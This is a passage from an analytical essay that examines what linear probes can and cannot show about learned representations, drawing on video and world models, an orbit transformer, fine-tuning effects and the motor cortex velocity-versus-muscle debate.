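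The derivation approximates the change in s by the slope of s multiplied by the change in state, and it approximates g by a linear function. It builds the probe from the average slope of s because the slope may vary from state to state while the probe's weights are fixed. The term containing K covers the resulting error.

For nonlinear quantities, this term can make the bound almost useless. Suppose s = x² and positions are symmetric around 0. The slope is 2x, which averages to 0, so the probe in the derivation always outputs 0. Even if the network predicts the next position perfectly, the bound doesn't rule out an R² of 0 for the change in x².

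The bound also requires g to be nearly linear. Suppose h stores the cube root of the distance to the next position, and g(h) = h³. Prediction is then perfect, and for s = x every term on the right of the bound is 0, so the bound implies a perfect probe. But if the distances are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the best linear probe for them has an R² of only 45/49, or about 0.92. The bound fails here because its derivation approximates g by its slope at h = 0, which is 0 for a cube.

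### Does an accurate probe show a good model?

Even when these conditions hold, the bound is one-sided, because a probe's score doesn't depend on how later weights transform the activation.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate this with the cart and pole. They used the true state as the representation and added noise only to the model's predicted transitions. As they increased the noise, the forecasts and the controller's performance got worse, while linear and nonlinear probes kept an R² of 1.

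The bound is therefore more informative when a probe fails than when it succeeds. If g is linear and the best linear probe can't recover the distance to the next position, the network's prediction error must be at least as large as the probe's error. If the probe succeeds, the network may still predict poorly.

Training a network to predict also doesn't guarantee that every relevant quantity will become more readable. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained recurrent networks to predict a bird's distance readings in the game Flappy Bird, then added a loss term that rewarded linear readability of the bird's height, vertical velocity and rotation. Features left out of that term became more readable than in an untrained network, but only when the term was present. Adding the term also improved prediction about as much as doubling the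 network's size.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new versions of three pixel-based world models with the true velocities added to the visual representation. They then compared each network's forecast of its own internal state ten steps ahead with the state it reached. R² rose from 0.30 to 0.81 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.97 to nearly 1 for LeWM, but fell from 0.64 to 0.38 for DreamerV3. So adding velocity can help some of these networks forecast, but the experiment doesn't show how the original versions used the velocity they had inferred.

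### How fine-tuning changes the evidence

Some researchers test what a network has learned by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a new task. Internò and colleagues argue that the extra training can create or destroy the information the test is meant to find.

Their clearest example of fine-tuning creating information comes from simulated supernovae, where every network they trained predicted the next state poorly. The target was total internal energy, which isn't a rate of change. Linear probes on the frozen networks had an average error of about 140%. Fine-tuning an entire network reduced the error to 18%, but the network had then learned the answer from the labels, so the lower error is little evidence of what it had learned before fine-tuning.

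On a simulated layer of turbulent gas, a probe on the frozen network correlated 0.83 with the true energy, compared with 0.32 for a regression on the raw input. The regression was probably too weak a baseline. Energy in this simulation is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the four inputs. The network probe used the same weights at every grid point, while the raw regression fit 65,536 separate weights. A regression with four shared weights could calculate the current energy exactly and would be a fairer comparison.

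Their orbit experiment responds to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, whose negative result about Newton's laws relied on fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues probed a similar transformer for gravitational force. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
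| Linear probe on frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen network | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After fine-tuning, the units that had changed most were less correlated with speed and distance from the star, but no less correlated with mass. Fine-tuning can therefore remove most of the information about force that was readable in a network, so a failure afterwards doesn't show that the original network lacked it.

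The fine-tuning data could explain much of the damage, because every example had a star of mass 1.0, while the original training data covered a wide range. Fitting the frozen-network probe to the same narrow data would show how much of the damage came from changing the network. The force result supports the first claim, because force is decodable, and half of the second, because force is more readable than in the raw input. There is no untrained baseline. A correlation of 0.91 means that R² can't be above 0.83.

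### Velocity or muscles in motor cortex?

Neuroscientists debated this kind of inference long before anyone probed a video network. In 1982, Georgopoulos and colleagues reported recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys moving a handle towards targets in eight directions. Of the 323 cells, 241 fired most when the monkey moved in the cell's preferred direction, and less as the movement turned away from it.

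The population vector is the sum of the cells' preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly the cell fires. It points roughly where the hand is going, and in 1999 Moran and Schwartz reported that its length follows the hand's speed. A linear readout therefore recovers hand velocity, which many took as evidence that motor cortex specifies the movement and lower circuits control the muscles.

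Todorov (2000), in *Direct cortical control of muscle activation in voluntary arm movements*, showed that a cortex controlling muscles would produce much the same correlations. An active muscle pulls less strongly when it is shorter and when it is shortening faster. For movement along a line, we can write the force as c − bv − kx, where c is the activation, v the velocity and x the position. Force also equals mass times acceleration, so the activation needed for a movement is

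c = ma + bv + kx

The muscle command must include a velocity term to make up for the force the muscle loses as it shortens. For example, suppose the mass m is 1 kilogram, the damping b is 10 newton-seconds per metre, the stiffness k is 50 newtons per metre, and the hand swings smoothly back and forth once a second. A linear probe recovers velocity from the command with an R² of 0.97. At two swings a second, acceleration contributes more to the command, and R² falls to 0.58.

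Georgopoulos and Ashe, and separately Moran and Schwartz, disputed Todorov's conclusion in the same journal later that year. The cortex may not control muscles directly, since much of its output reaches them through spinal circuits, which could translate a more abstract command. There was also evidence that many cells don't behave like muscles. In 1999, Kakei, Hoffman and Strick had monkeys move their wrists with the forearm in different postures, which changes the direction in which each muscle pulls. Of 88 cells, 28 changed their activity as muscles do, but 44 followed the direction of movement in space. Such cells could still contribute to muscle commands, because a weighted sum of many cells' activity needn't resemble the activity of any one cell.

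A researcher can break the correlation between velocity and muscle activation by adding a load that pulls on the hand. If the hand still follows the same path, its velocity stays the same but the muscles must work differently. Kalaska and colleagues tried this in 1989 and found that many motor cortex cells changed their activity with the direction of the load, which a pure velocity signal wouldn't do.

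Scott, Gribble and colleagues (2001) also found that when monkeys reached in a horizontal plane, the population vector pointed systematically away from the hand's direction of movement. The cells' preferred directions were unevenly distributed, in a way that matched the mechanical power needed at the shoulder and elbow.

Later work suggests that a muscle code is too simple as well. Russo, Bittner and colleagues (2018) recorded from motor cortex as monkeys turned a hand pedal. The activity of single cells often resembled muscle activity, but the activity of the whole population didn't. Similar patterns of population activity rarely led to very different ones, unlike similar patterns of muscle activity. In network models, this property made the output more resistant to noise. Much of the activity in motor cortex may therefore help generate muscle commands without copying either the commands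 or the movement.

Stimulation tests what activity in the cortex causes. In 2002, Graziano, Taylor and Moore stimulated sites in monkeys' motor and premotor cortex for half a second each time. At many sites, the hand moved towards the same final posture from different starting points. The muscle equation predicts this shared endpoint, because under a constant activation c the hand comes to rest at x = c/k. If the stimulation had only set the hand's velocity, the hand should have moved in the same direction each time.

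However, stimulation, like an edit to a network, can create activity that wouldn't normally occur. Griffin, Hudson and colleagues (2011) found that long trains of stimulation replaced the natural signals to the muscles instead of adding to them. The shared endpoint is therefore consistent with muscle control, but it is weaker evidence of what the cortex does during an ordinary reach.

Brain–computer interfaces that move a cursor using velocity decoded from the cortex work well, but they can't settle the dispute either. Engineers supply the connection between the neurons and the cursor, so success requires only that velocity is decodable. *The Objective Decides* had the same problem when it fitted a new output to a network's frozen activations.

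### The cases compared

| Case | Input and target | Baselines for that target | Interventions | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 | 16 frames; speed, direction and acceleration | None | Blocking attention and editing direction, both scored by probes | Speed and direction are decodable; acceleration can't be separated from average speed |
| WAN, CogVideoX and LTX | Whole clip; initial velocity | Other trained networks only | None on velocity | Velocity is decodable |
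| Wan 2.2 | Noised clip; each object's velocity at each moment | None | None on velocity | None |
| TD-MPC2 and LeWM | Three frames; velocity of cart and pole | Shuffled targets, one frame | Supplying true velocity during training | Velocity is decodable |
| Orbit transformer | Past orbit; gravitational force | Raw input | None on force | Force is decodable, and more readable than in the input |
| Motor cortex | Recorded neurons; hand velocity | Muscle-control model | Loads and stimulation | Velocity is decodable; loads count against a pure velocity code |
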